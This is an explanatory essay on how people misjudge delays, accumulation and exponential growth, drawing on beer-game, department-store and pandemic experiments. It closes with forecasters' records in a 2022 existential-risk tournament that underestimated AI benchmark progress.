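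*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) describes a simpler example, in which a waiter in a busy restaurant thinks he can tell which customers will tip well. He serves those customers better, and they leave larger tips. He could be completely wrong about the customers and still get this result, as long as people tip more for good service. Like the beer game players who blamed their customers, he mistakes the effect of his own actions for information about other people.

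### What would expose the error

Keeping records of the rejected applicants can make matters worse. If the firm traced all 800, it would find that half had succeeded, compared with 80% of those it accepted. The selector would take this as proof of her judgment, although the mentors and training caused the whole difference. The records become useful if the firm also knows how much mentoring and training raise the success rate, or if some of the rejected people got similar help elsewhere.

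A better test is to give a few places to applicants the selector rejected. Suppose the firm fills 20 of the 200 places at random from this group, gives these people the same help as the others, and doesn't tell the mentors who they are. If the selector has no skill, about 16 of the 20 will succeed, the same 80% as everyone else. If she is the skilled selector, with a hit rate of 88%, about 78% of the people she rejected would succeed with help. The firm would then have about two fewer successes a year because of the test. But it would need about four years of results for a ten-point gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

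The waiter could give poor service to some of the customers he expects to tip well and good service to some of the others. If the tips depend on the service rather than his predictions, he has learned that he can't read customers. The general manager at the carmaker tried something similar when he took over a plant earlier in his career. His predecessor blamed the plant's poor performance on one man in particular. The new manager waited two or three months, then gave the man as much responsibility as he would take, and the man became one of the best people in the plant. The predecessor may have misjudged him, or the responsibility may have changed him. Either way, if the predecessor had kept blaming the man, he would never have found out how well the man could do.

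A factory could compare the two policies by pressing one crew for output and protecting maintenance time for another, but the comparison has to outlast the delay. In the worked example, the crew under pressure makes more parts every week until week 9, so a two-month trial would make the wrong policy look better. It would help to count process problems as well as parts, because the problems start to build up after the first week. The successful programme at the carmaker did something similar. Every plant had to work out what share of a product's time in the factory went on useful work, which was often less than 1%.

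The simulated manager could discover the delay by making one large change and then leaving everything alone. The payoff would jump to 39.7, stay there, and drop to 35.5 when the delay had passed. A manager who keeps adjusting never sees the jump and the drop separately. Real results are noisier, so a real manager might have to repeat the test several times. Someone whose forecasts about AI change what happens can't repeat the test or set aside a comparison group.

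Even where a test is possible, people may not want to run it. The waiter would have to risk giving poor service to customers he expects to tip well, which will cost him money if he is right about them. Einhorn and Hogarth think this conflict between earning and learning is common, and they are not convinced that people who understood it would choose to learn.

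## Judging accumulation and exponential growth

The waiter, the selector and the beer game players all misjudged results that they had helped to produce. In the laboratory experiments below, people read a graph or continue a series of numbers, and their answers don't change what happens next. These tasks are closer to forecasting than running a warehouse is. Most educated people find them difficult, even though they have no hidden delays and usually no noise.

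### A bathtub and a department store

In *Bathtub dynamics* (2000), Booth Sweeney and Sterman gave graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and draining out, then asked them to sketch how the amount of water would change. The patterns were simple, but fewer than half of the students got them right, as Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman report in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (2008). Students made similar mistakes when working out a firm's cash balance from its receipts and spending.

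Cronin and colleagues used a department store instead of a bath. They gave 173 graduate students, mainly from MIT, a graph with two lines. One line showed how many people entered the store each minute for half an hour, and the other showed how many left. All the students had taken calculus. They answered four questions:

- When did the most people enter the store?
- When did the most people leave it?
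- When was the store fullest?
- When was it emptiest?

The last two questions can be answered without a running total. The number of people in the store rises as long as more people enter than leave, so it peaks where the two lines cross, at minute 13, and falls after that. The area between the lines is clearly larger after minute 13 than before it, so the store loses more people than it gained, and the number is lowest at minute 30.

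Nearly everyone could read the graph, and 96% and 95% answered the two questions about flows correctly. Only 44% knew when the store was fullest and 31% when it was emptiest, even though Cronin and colleagues accepted answers that were a minute out. Another 17% said the graph didn't contain enough information to tell when the store was fullest, and 25% said the same about when it was emptiest. The graph doesn't show how many people were in the store at the start, but that number affects only how full the store gets, not when it is fullest or emptiest.

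The most common mistake was to say that the store was fullest when it was gaining people fastest (29%) and emptiest when it was losing them fastest (30%). Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people assume that a stock has the same shape as its flows.

Suppose someone applies the shortcut to a store that has 100 people in it, where 10 people leave every minute and fewer people enter each minute than the minute before.

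| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Net change | In the store at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | +20 | 120 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 | +15 | 135 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | +10 | 145 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | +5 | 150 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 150 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | −5 | 145 |

The store keeps filling for four minutes while the number of people entering falls by half. Someone who expects the number of people inside to rise and fall with the number entering would wrongly say that the store was emptying from the start. Similarly, the number of computer chips in use can keep growing for years after sales of new chips start to fall, as long as people buy more chips than they retire.

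Cronin and colleagues tested whether people picture stocks this way by asking 282 more students in the same MIT course to sketch the number of people in the store for one of eight patterns of entering and leaving. Overall, 54% drew the right general shape, and 71% of the wrong sketches matched the shape of the inflow or the net flow.

In one of the eight patterns, as in the table, the inflow was falling but the store was still filling. Students got 44% of these sketches wrong, but only a third of the wrong sketches, or about 15% of all sketches for this pattern, showed the number of people falling. Nearly half of the wrong sketches were straight rising lines, from students who saw that the store was filling but missed that it was filling more and more slowly.

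### Emissions and the atmosphere

The shortcut does more harm when a stock takes decades to respond. Sterman and Booth Sweeney studied such a case in *Understanding public complacency about climate change* (2007). Human activity was then adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere about twice as fast as natural processes removed them. Even if emissions fell, the concentration would keep rising until emissions matched removals.

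Cronin and colleagues report that the vast majority of adults in these experiments expected the concentration to follow the same pattern as emissions. These adults concluded that the concentration could level off while emissions stayed above removal, which is like expecting a bath never to overflow when it fills faster than it drains. Someone who believes this may think slowing the growth of emissions is enough to stop climate change.

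A rough calculation shows how long a gas could keep accumulating after emissions start to fall. Suppose the world emits 10 units of the gas a year, nature removes 5, and governments cut emissions by 0.2 units every year. Emissions then take 25 years to fall to 5 units. If removal stays constant, which is a simplification, the stock grows throughout that time, by about 62 units in total. That equals more than 12 years of growth at the original rate.

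Anyone who expected the concentration to fall along with emissions would see it keep rising for 25 years and think the policy was failing. Like the plant manager who expected his improvement programme to show results in three months, they might give up on a policy that was working. The delay comes entirely from accumulation, so the concentration would still peak 25 years after emissions did even if every cut took effect the day it was announced.

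### Wording, graphs and effort

Cronin and colleagues tested whether people made errors in the store task because the graph was unfamiliar, rather than because they misunderstood accumulation. They gave 271 students a simpler version that covered only 12 minutes, with the same numbers shown as a line graph, a bar chart, a table or a written description. The share who identified the minute when the store was fullest was 52% with the line graph, 69% with the bar chart, 54% with the table and 47% with the text. The difference between bars and lines could be chance (p = 0.07), but with only about 60 to 80 people per format, a real advantage for bars is quite possible.

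The format had a clearer effect on which mistake students made. Among those who were wrong about the fullest minute, 44% of those with the line graph chose the minute of fastest growth, compared with 16% of those with bars, 3% with the table and 6% with the text. This minute doesn't stand out in a table, and about half or more of the students who answered incorrectly with a table or text said that the answer couldn't be determined. Use of the correlation heuristic therefore depends partly on having a graph that makes the fastest growth easy to see, but students without the graph still often couldn't find the answer.

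Changing the story used to present the task made no clear difference to how well people did. Cronin and colleagues also described the task as water in a bathtub and as the distance between two cars. Overall, 28% of the 47 undergraduates correctly said when the stock was largest. With 13 to 18 people per story, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

Lack of effort is another possible explanation. In a further experiment, 32 undergraduates could leave as soon as they had answered all four questions correctly, but otherwise had to stay for up to an hour. On their first attempt, 16% were right about the fullest minute and 13% about the emptiest, no better than a group with no such incentive. The experimenter gave them only outcome feedback, telling them which answers were wrong but not why, and they tried again. By the sixth attempt, 81% and 84% respectively had answered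 correctly, but the rest never did. Some may have succeeded without understanding the problem, since trying one prominent point on the graph after another would eventually produce the right answers.

In a more revealing test, 37 undergraduates wrote down how many people were in an initially empty store after each of five minutes, with 10 people entering and 5 leaving every minute. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Nearly half got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5 every time. Doing this exercise first seems to have helped somewhat with the usual questions. On those, 27% correctly identified the minute when the store was fullest, compared with 8% of a similar group that had skipped the exercise, and 38% identified when it was emptiest, compared with 16%. Both differences just missed statistical significance. All the students who then found the fullest minute had done the exercise correctly.

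The dispute over format continued after these experiments, with some researchers suspecting that the standard graph leads people to look at single points instead of the relation between the two lines. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* describes an experiment with 400 people that tested simple ways of getting them to think more analytically. The experiment reproduced the original failure, but also found several variables that influenced people's answers. The 44% and 31% are therefore results for one graph and one group of students, and a better presentation might well raise them. But presentation is much less likely to explain the whole problem, because many people could not keep a running total of constant flows.

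### Doubling against a straight line

A quantity grows exponentially if it increases by the same percentage in every period. The correlation heuristic works only in this case, because a stock with an exponentially growing net inflow ends up growing exponentially too. People still underestimate exponential growth, though, because they tend to extend a curve as if it were a straight line or close to one.

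Suppose a quantity has gone from 100 to 200 to 400. It will keep doubling, but a forecaster notices that it last rose by 200 and adds 200 for each future period.

| Periods from now | Actual value | Straight-line guess | Guess as a share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 600 | 75% |
| 2 | 1,600 | 800 | 50% |
| 3 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 4 | 6,400 | 1,200 | 19% |
| 5 | 12,800 | 1,400 | 11% |

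The forecast for the next period is only a quarter too low. If the forecaster draws a new straight line every period, using the latest rise, each next-period forecast is a quarter too low and each five-period forecast is about a ninth of the true value. The next-period results arrive first and make the method look tolerable. The error in a five-period forecast doesn't show up until five periods later, and by then the forecaster has replaced that forecast.

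Psychologists have studied this mistake, called exponential growth bias, since Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published *Misperception of exponential growth* in 1975. If a series grows by a factor of $e^b$ in each period, they found that people continue it as if the factor were

$$\alpha\,e^{\beta b}$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 or slightly more, and $\beta$ is typically below 0.2. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) give these figures in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. For a quantity that doubles, $e^b$ is 2. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, people expect growth of about 15% a period. Over five periods they would expect the quantity to double once, from 400 to 800, when it actually doubles five times. That is even lower than the straight-line guess.

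In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) called the 1975 study "seriously flawed", though researchers increasingly cite it. Hamann treats the episode as a reminder that even experienced researchers readily underestimate exponential growth. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias, and evidence for the bias has to come from later work.

Later studies using other methods have also found that people underestimate exponential growth. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. People extended straight trends precisely and with little bias, but often underestimated exponential ones. General carelessness or trouble with graphs is an unlikely explanation, since either should have made people worse at extending the straight trends too.

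The bias also appears over horizons as long as an AI forecaster's. In an experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years, so they greatly underestimated what they would have at retirement. For example, $10,000 that earns 5% a year grows to about $70,000 in 40 years. Someone who assumes the interest stays at the first year's $500 would expect only $30,000.

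### Estimates during the pandemic

People underestimated exponential growth in COVID-19 cases even though everyone had a reason to follow it. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In one, people estimated the number of cases in the United States on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates formed almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

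This experiment also helps answer an objection to the whole line of research, that low forecasts may come from a sensible belief that growth will slow. Its participants were estimating days that had already passed, and a belief about the future can't explain why they got the shape of the past wrong. The objection still applies to forecasts, because exponential growth outside the laboratory always ends. An epidemic eventually runs short of people to infect, just as Paich and Sterman's product launch ran short of customers. Forecasters have also underestimated AI benchmark scores, and we can't tell from low forecasts alone whether they were assuming linear growth or expecting a slowdown.

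The participants may not have followed the news closely. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, and Lammers and colleagues connect this difference with President Trump's remarks playing down the virus. If that is right, part of the error came from what people had heard rather than from how they reason about growth.

*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports an experiment, run during the pandemic, in which 122 participants each looked at 20 graphs of an epidemic and predicted how it would continue. Even with the data in front of them, they predicted far too little growth, and they did worst when the epidemic was well advanced and the graph had a linear scale.

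The bias also distorts judgments about the benefit of slowing growth. If cases double every three days, they double ten times in 30 days and multiply by 1,024. If people reduce their contacts so that cases double every six days, they double only five times and multiply by 32. Halving the speed of growth therefore prevents about 97% of the cases. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports an experiment in which participants drastically underestimated this kind of benefit when they judged it from daily growth rates.

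### Aids that reduced the error

Knowing about the bias did not protect people from it. In that experiment, 83% to 91% of the participants who estimated numbers of cases, depending on the wording, expected others to guess too low, but they showed the same bias. Wagenaar and Timmers reported that having more data didn't help either.

Breaking the growth into steps helped more. In another of their experiments, Lammers and colleagues told everyone the current number of coronavirus cases and that it was doubling every three days. Half of the participants estimated only the number 15 days later. The others estimated the number at every three-day step up to day 15, and their final estimates were 173% higher. Both groups had the same facts, so much of the error must have come from not working through the doublings. This comparison doesn't show how close either group came to the 32-fold increase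 that five doublings imply.

Doubling times are also easier to use than percentages. Growth of about 26% a day is the same as doubling every three days, but the doubling time makes it much easier to see that cases will multiply by 32 in 15 days. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants showed less bias when they got the doubling time than when they got the daily growth rate.

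Another approach is to ask when a quantity will reach some level instead of how large it will be by some date. In the earlier table, the forecaster's guess for period 5 was 1,400, about a ninth of the true value. The quantity passes 1,400 after 1.8 periods, so the forecast is about three periods late. The same error looks less extreme when measured in time. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* recommends this framing, and its participants showed the bias when they estimated case numbers.

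A logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, can help people predict exponential growth from a graph. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which people are good at extending. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, predictions from such graphs came near the target. Showing the inverse of a growing quantity also helps. For a growing population, this could be the land available per person, which shrinks. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that decreasing series made the error considerably smaller, and that about a quarter of the people who saw them as numbers gave statistically correct answers.

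All these aids work best when someone already knows that growth is exponential and how fast it is. The experimenters supplied that information or built it into the data. A forecaster with a short, noisy record has to decide whether growth is exponential at all, and a logarithmic scale can't show whether the line will stay straight.

Mathematical training and experience seem to matter mainly by making people easier to teach. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) found no difference between people with more and less mathematical education before they received help with exponential graphs, but those with more education learned more from the help. Lammers and colleagues cite a similar finding that living through Israel's hyperinflation of the early 1980s, when prices grew exponentially, could make people more responsive to information that corrected the bias.

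## Twenty beer games in a row

Most players in the experiments described so far had few attempts. They played Sterman's beer game once and Paich and Sterman's product launch five times. Cleotilde Gonzalez studies dynamic decisions at Carnegie Mellon University. She and her colleagues suspected that such players did badly because they had too little practice. Air traffic controllers, for example, handle complex, fast-changing systems well, which would be hard to explain if people could not learn to do so.

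In 2006 Gonzalez and Wai-Tat Fu tested this in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* by having 20 people each play the beer game 20 times. The average cost fell from $372 in the first game to $153 in the eleventh and $91 in the twentieth. This is the strongest evidence in the field that people can learn to control a system with delays, although their version of the game was easier than Sterman's.

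### How the players improved

Each player was the distributor and ordered beer from the factory. The beer took three weeks to arrive. A game lasted 52 weeks. The wholesaler's orders started at four cases a week, rose to eight, fell back to four, dropped to two, and returned to four. These changes came up to two weeks earlier or later from one game to the next, so that players couldn't just memorise the dates.

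Before the first game, players did a 20-week practice run, which they had to repeat until they kept their stock and backlog below 20 cases and their total cost below $100. On average, they repeated it 3.4 times.

Even so, players made the usual mistake in the first game. They ordered heavily while demand was high, and when it fell around week 20, their stock rose to an average peak of about 30 cases. The peak was about 10 cases in game 11, and in game 20 stock stayed below five cases throughout.

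Fu and Gonzalez's significance tests are hard to trust because the paper gives two different results for the same comparison of costs, and both seem to be for a sample of 11 people instead of 20. But costs fell by three-quarters, and they also fell steeply in a second group of 20 people, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

To find out what had changed, Fu and Gonzalez asked half of the players to think aloud during games 1, 11 and 20. They counted how often players mentioned each kind of information when deciding what to order. The table shows the average counts, which appear to cover a whole game.

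| What players mentioned | Game 1 | Game 11 | Game 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler's orders | 17.9 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Their own stock or backlog | 16.9 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| The supply line | 2.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| What customers were ordering from the retailer | 0.6 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Plans or predictions | 0.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Anything else | 5.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In the first game, players mentioned their own stock eight times as often as the supply line. By the last game, they mentioned the supply line slightly more often. This doesn't prove that they gave a case on order its full weight, because Fu and Gonzalez, unlike Sterman, did not estimate the weights. But long practice may achieve something that an explanation does not. When Croson and colleagues explained the best rule to players in plain words, the explanation did not clearly change how the players treated the supply line.

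Players also discovered that a change in what customers bought from the retailer gave them early warning of a change in their own orders. The computer played the other three positions, and each simply ordered whatever its own customer had ordered, so the change reached the distributor later but unaltered. Suppose demand rises from four cases to eight and the change takes two weeks to reach the distributor. A distributor who waits for the wholesaler's larger order will be four cases short in each of the next three weeks, or 12 cases in all. One who reacts to the retailer's customers can order two weeks sooner and will be only four cases short in total.

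### Showing players less

In a second experiment, Fu and Gonzalez removed most of the numbers from the screen. Another 20 people saw only the wholesaler's orders, their own stock or backlog, the supply line, and what customers were ordering from the retailer. Their first game cost an average of $218, about 40% less than the first game cost players who saw the full screen.

This advantage did not last. The two groups had similar costs by about game 10, and the second group averaged $157 in game 11 and $86 in game 20. The simpler screen seems to have saved players time working out which numbers mattered.

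A company could also give its managers a simpler screen, but someone would first have to know which numbers to keep. Fu and Gonzalez knew because they had built the simulation. Anyone facing an unfamiliar system has to learn this from experience, which took these players about ten complete games.

### An easier game than Sterman's

Computer partners made the game much easier, because the distributor didn't have to cope with other people's overreactions. The first game cost $372 over 52 weeks, whereas Sterman's distributors had averaged $630 over about 36 weeks. This comparison is rough, because the two games had different patterns of demand.

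The computer partners also removed most of the action feedback, so results were delayed but hardly confounded. The simulated wholesaler kept passing on its own customer's orders whatever the distributor did. A player who ordered badly saw the harm to their own stock but, unlike Sterman's players, could not create the demand they were trying to predict.

The demand was also quite predictable for anyone who had played before. It always rose, fell, fell again and recovered. Fu and Gonzalez seem to have shifted all the changes in a game by the same number of weeks, so a player who noticed when the first one came could have worked out when the others would come. As an example of the planning remarks players made, they give "I know that the demand is going to increase in a few weeks". A player could say this after understanding how orders travel along the chain, or after seeing the same thing happen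 in 19 earlier games.

Fu and Gonzalez conclude that their results refute the pessimistic view, which they attribute to Sterman, that people lack the "cognitive machinery" to deal with dynamic systems. The results do rule out the strongest version of that view. But Fu and Gonzalez give no benchmark cost, so we can't tell how close the players came to the best possible result. They also didn't test whether the players could have handled a new pattern of demand or human partners, and all the players came from one university community.

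### Learning by remembering

Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere (2003), *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making*, presents a theory of how practice produces such improvements. According to the theory, people store examples of past decisions, called instances. Each instance records the situation, the decision, and how good it seemed. When a similar situation comes up, the person recalls the earlier decision and adjusts it to fit. Beginners have few instances, so they start with simple rules of thumb and rely on those rules less as they accumulate instances.

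Martin, Gonzalez and Lebiere, in *Learning to Make Decisions in Dynamic Environments*, built a computer model of a beer game player who learns mainly in this way. Before each order, the simulated player predicts its stock and backlog for the following week and searches its memory for a similar week. Each memory receives a score:

$$M = A - 1.5\sum_i (1 - s_i)$$

Here $A$ is the strength of the memory, including a little random variation, and $s_i$ is how similar feature $i$ of the remembered week is to the same feature of the week being predicted, from 0 to 1. The simulated player recalls the memory with the highest score, if that score is above −1.

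Suppose the player expects to have 10 cases in stock and no backlog, and every memory has a strength of 0. A week with 12 cases and no backlog might have similarities of 0.8 and 1, which gives a score of −0.3. A week with 30 cases and no backlog might have similarities of 0.2 and 1, which gives a score of −1.2. The player recalls the first week and bases its order on what happened then. If its memory held only the second week, it would recall nothing and fall back on a rule of thumb, such as ordering what its customer had just ordered, plus a little more if stock was falling.

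Martin and colleagues compared the model with 11 students who had played 20 games each. Demand followed the same pattern in every game, rising once from four cases to eight. The students improved until about the ninth game, by which time they were building up stock before the increase. The model's average costs followed a similar curve, although the model learned faster and ended up doing slightly worse than the students.

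The model doesn't represent the supply line or the three-week delay, but it still learned to damp the swings in its stock by using stored examples of similar weeks. So a player could improve a great deal at the beer game without understanding why it behaves as it does. The match between the two curves is only modest evidence that people learn this way, since many kinds of learning produce costs that fall quickly and then level off. Martin and colleagues call their own results far from conclusive. In a later, more general account of the theory, Gonzalez (2023) calls it precise in some respects and still vague in others. Fu and Gonzalez's players also talked about the supply line more and more, which suggests that they learned more than a collection of examples.

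Instance-based learning works only if situations recur. In 20 games, a distributor has many chances to see what happens when stock is low and demand has just risen. For someone watching a quantity that grows every year, no past year resembles the present one, and even the closest match comes from when the quantity was smaller. Paich and Sterman's players had a similar problem when they built for the size of earlier markets.

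Gonzalez and Quesada point out in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* that delay also makes learning harder because the learner has to remember which earlier situation and action to credit for a result. Beer game players have to think back only three weeks, or a few moves. Martin and colleagues noticed that players often looked at their stock immediately after placing an order, even though the order could not affect it for at least three weeks.

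### Control without explanation

*On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three experiments in which practice made people better at controlling simple simulated systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved people's answers but not their control, unless they also had to think aloud while controlling the system.

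One of the systems was a sugar factory, in which the player chooses how many workers to employ. If $W_t$ is the number of workers in hundreds and $P_t$ is output in thousands of tons, the factory follows the equation

$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1}$$

Both numbers stay between 1 and 12, and output usually includes a small random change. Ignoring that change, suppose output is 5,000 tons and the player wants 9,000. Hiring 700 workers produces exactly that (14 − 5 = 9). But if the player keeps the same 700 workers, output drops back to 5,000 tons, then returns to 9,000, and keeps alternating. To stay at 9,000 tons, the player has to move to 900 workers as soon as output gets there. With enough practice, a person can learn to do this without discovering the equation.

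Berry and Broadbent also found that the people who controlled the system best tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Some psychologists took this as evidence that people have separate conscious and unconscious ways of learning, which can interfere with each other. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, proposed a simpler explanation. The factory has 144 combinations of current output and workforce, and participants were asked what would happen after some of them. Good players quickly reach the target and stay near it, so they see only a few of these combinations and learn fewer of the answers than bad players, who wander through more of them.

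Their first experiment, with 38 students in Bonn, partly supported this. In the second half of the task, the more often students were on target, the fewer combinations they had seen (a correlation of −0.40), and the more combinations they had seen, the more questions they answered correctly (0.37). But the link between good control and poor answers was too weak to distinguish from chance. In a second experiment, some students got a new target in every round, which made them see more combinations. These students answered fewer questions correctly than those with a constant target, the reverse of what Buchner and colleagues had expected. The variety may have given them less chance to learn any one part of the system well.

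More practice may eventually bring understanding too. Hsiao and Richardson describe an experiment by Sanderson in which people's control and knowledge improved together after enough practice. It is therefore unclear whether the gap Berry and Broadbent found is permanent or a stage learners pass through.

Many of the written questions were in effect forecasting problems, in which people had to predict the factory's next output from its current state and a decision. People who had learned to keep the factory near its target could still be poor at predicting what it would do away from that target. A rough feel for the system is good enough for control because people can correct a mistake on the next move, but a forecaster who makes a single prediction can't correct it.

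### What helps besides practice

Since people learn slowly from practice, researchers have looked for information that would help them learn faster. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid, 1993) compared outcome feedback with two other kinds of information in an experiment where people managed simulated software projects. Cognitive feedback told the managers how the task worked, and feedforward gave them strategy advice in advance. The managers who received cognitive feedback did best, followed by those with feedforward. Those with only outcome feedback did poorly, and Hsiao and Richardson note that their decisions also fluctuated more.

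Goodwin's master's-length thesis, *Feedback in dynamic decision making* (1991), reports the same advantage for cognitive feedback in the same kind of simulated project. Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid supervised the thesis, and it may describe the same experiment or an early version of it, so it adds little independent support.

The managers who had cognitive feedback took longer to decide and asked for more information. Cognitive feedback is also not always the best aid. In another experiment that Hsiao and Richardson review, Maxwell found that giving people decision rules helped more than teaching them about causes and effects. Maxwell's rules covered different scenarios and goals, so they may have been more useful than Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid's advice. Across the studies in the review, decision rules nearly always improved people's results, but it was doubtful whether they improved understanding.

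The kind of information players get also matters. Telling players in advance that there would be delays did not help them in Brehmer's study, but players did better when other researchers explained how the delays worked. Stanley and colleagues gave beginners transcripts of experienced players thinking aloud. Transcripts from the end of the experienced players' practice helped, presumably because by then those players had something useful to pass on. Stanley and colleagues also found that thinking aloud improved people's own control after 200 trials. Half of Fu and Gonzalez's players thought aloud in three games, which may have helped them a little too.

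Advice does not necessarily make people better forecasters. In *Feedforward Effects on Predictions in a Dynamic Battle Scenario*, Gonzalez, Martin and Hansberger had students defend an airfield in a video game ten times and predict their chance of winning before each battle. Half first read ten pieces of advice from an army officer with 22 years' experience. The advice did not reliably improve their predictions or their chance of winning, although they did learn to win faster. With only nine students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The advice may also have been too general for people with no military training.

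All these aids require someone who already understands the system. Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid could tell managers how their projects worked because a computer model generated the results. When nobody has such a model, or experts disagree about it, a learner may have only outcome feedback, which was the least useful kind of information in their experiment.

### How many runs it takes

Researchers still know little about whether such learning lasts or carries over to real decisions. *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies from 2010 to 2024 in which people learned by building or using models of complex systems. Only eight measured how well people's decisions turned out, and all eight were laboratory experiments. The review found no field evidence that working with a model improves real decisions.

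Most of the studies tested people within minutes or hours, so they don't show how long the learning lasts or whether people can apply it elsewhere. Gary and Wood's study is an exception, because its players returned after fifteen weeks. O'Neill and colleagues point out that someone who understands only a few important loops may still decide well. One person classified the studies, so the exact counts depend partly on their judgment, but long-term and real-world evidence is clearly scarce.

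How many runs people need probably depends on the task. Gary and Wood's players made most of their gains in three product launches, while Martin and colleagues' students kept improving for about nine beer games. Fu and Gonzalez's players had made nearly four-fifths of their total savings by game 11, but they cut their costs by another 40% between then and game 20.

Complete runs seem to matter more than the number of decisions. A player in week 25 of the first game had placed 25 orders but had not yet seen demand drop to two cases, so could not have learned to prepare for it. At a real business's pace of one order a week, nine games would take nine years and 20 games would take 20 years. People forecasting AI get only one run, while Fu and Gonzalez's players reached their final results after 20 complete runs and 1,040 decisions.

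## The 2022 existential risk tournament, scored in 2025

Forecasters can't repeat the twenty-first century for practice, but they can make many smaller forecasts and find out within a few years how they turned out. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected such forecasts from 169 people, along with their views on whether humanity would survive until 2100. In September 2025 it reported scores for the first 38 of the 172 questions. Participants had underestimated AI, and their accuracy had almost no relation to how dangerous they thought the century would be.

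### Four months of argument

Some participants were superforecasters, people with a proven record on questions that resolve within about two years. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar risks. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other pages on the institute's site reverse the two numbers. The difference is too small to matter for the results below.

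Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed theirs with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The institute next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and members of the merged groups argued again and could revise their answers. Participants had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made others more accurate. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

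The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster put these at 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) confirms that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

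The format may partly explain this. One participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled that replies often took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten the question and had to rely on their notes. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about extinction, so the tournament's experts may have been more worried than experts in general.

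### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

The table shows the probability that each group assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Three are scores on benchmarks, or standard tests. The fourth is AI systems' gold-level performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

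| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gives something a 2.3% chance isn't necessarily wrong when it happens, because events with that probability should happen about once in 43 times. But here all four surprises were in the same direction. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 using the experts'.

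The four results were not independent, since better language models raised all the scores at once. If the olympiad result guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would be 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The right figure for each group lies between that and the figure that assumes independence. The forecasters got less feedback than four independent results would have given them, because one mistake about the speed of AI progress could have caused all four errors.

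By contrast, participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

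So these forecasters were not pessimists about technology in general. Exponential growth bias can't explain the whole record either, because someone who extends every curve as a straight line would hardly have expected carbon capture to grow so much. The forecasters may also have neglected the delay in building plants. Any large plant capturing carbon in 2024 probably had to be under construction by 2022 or soon after, so projects already in the supply line determined much of the answer.

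The superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on climate. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because experts tend to expect rapid change. This is only a guess, since the AI and climate experts were presumably mostly different people.

### Losing to simple rules

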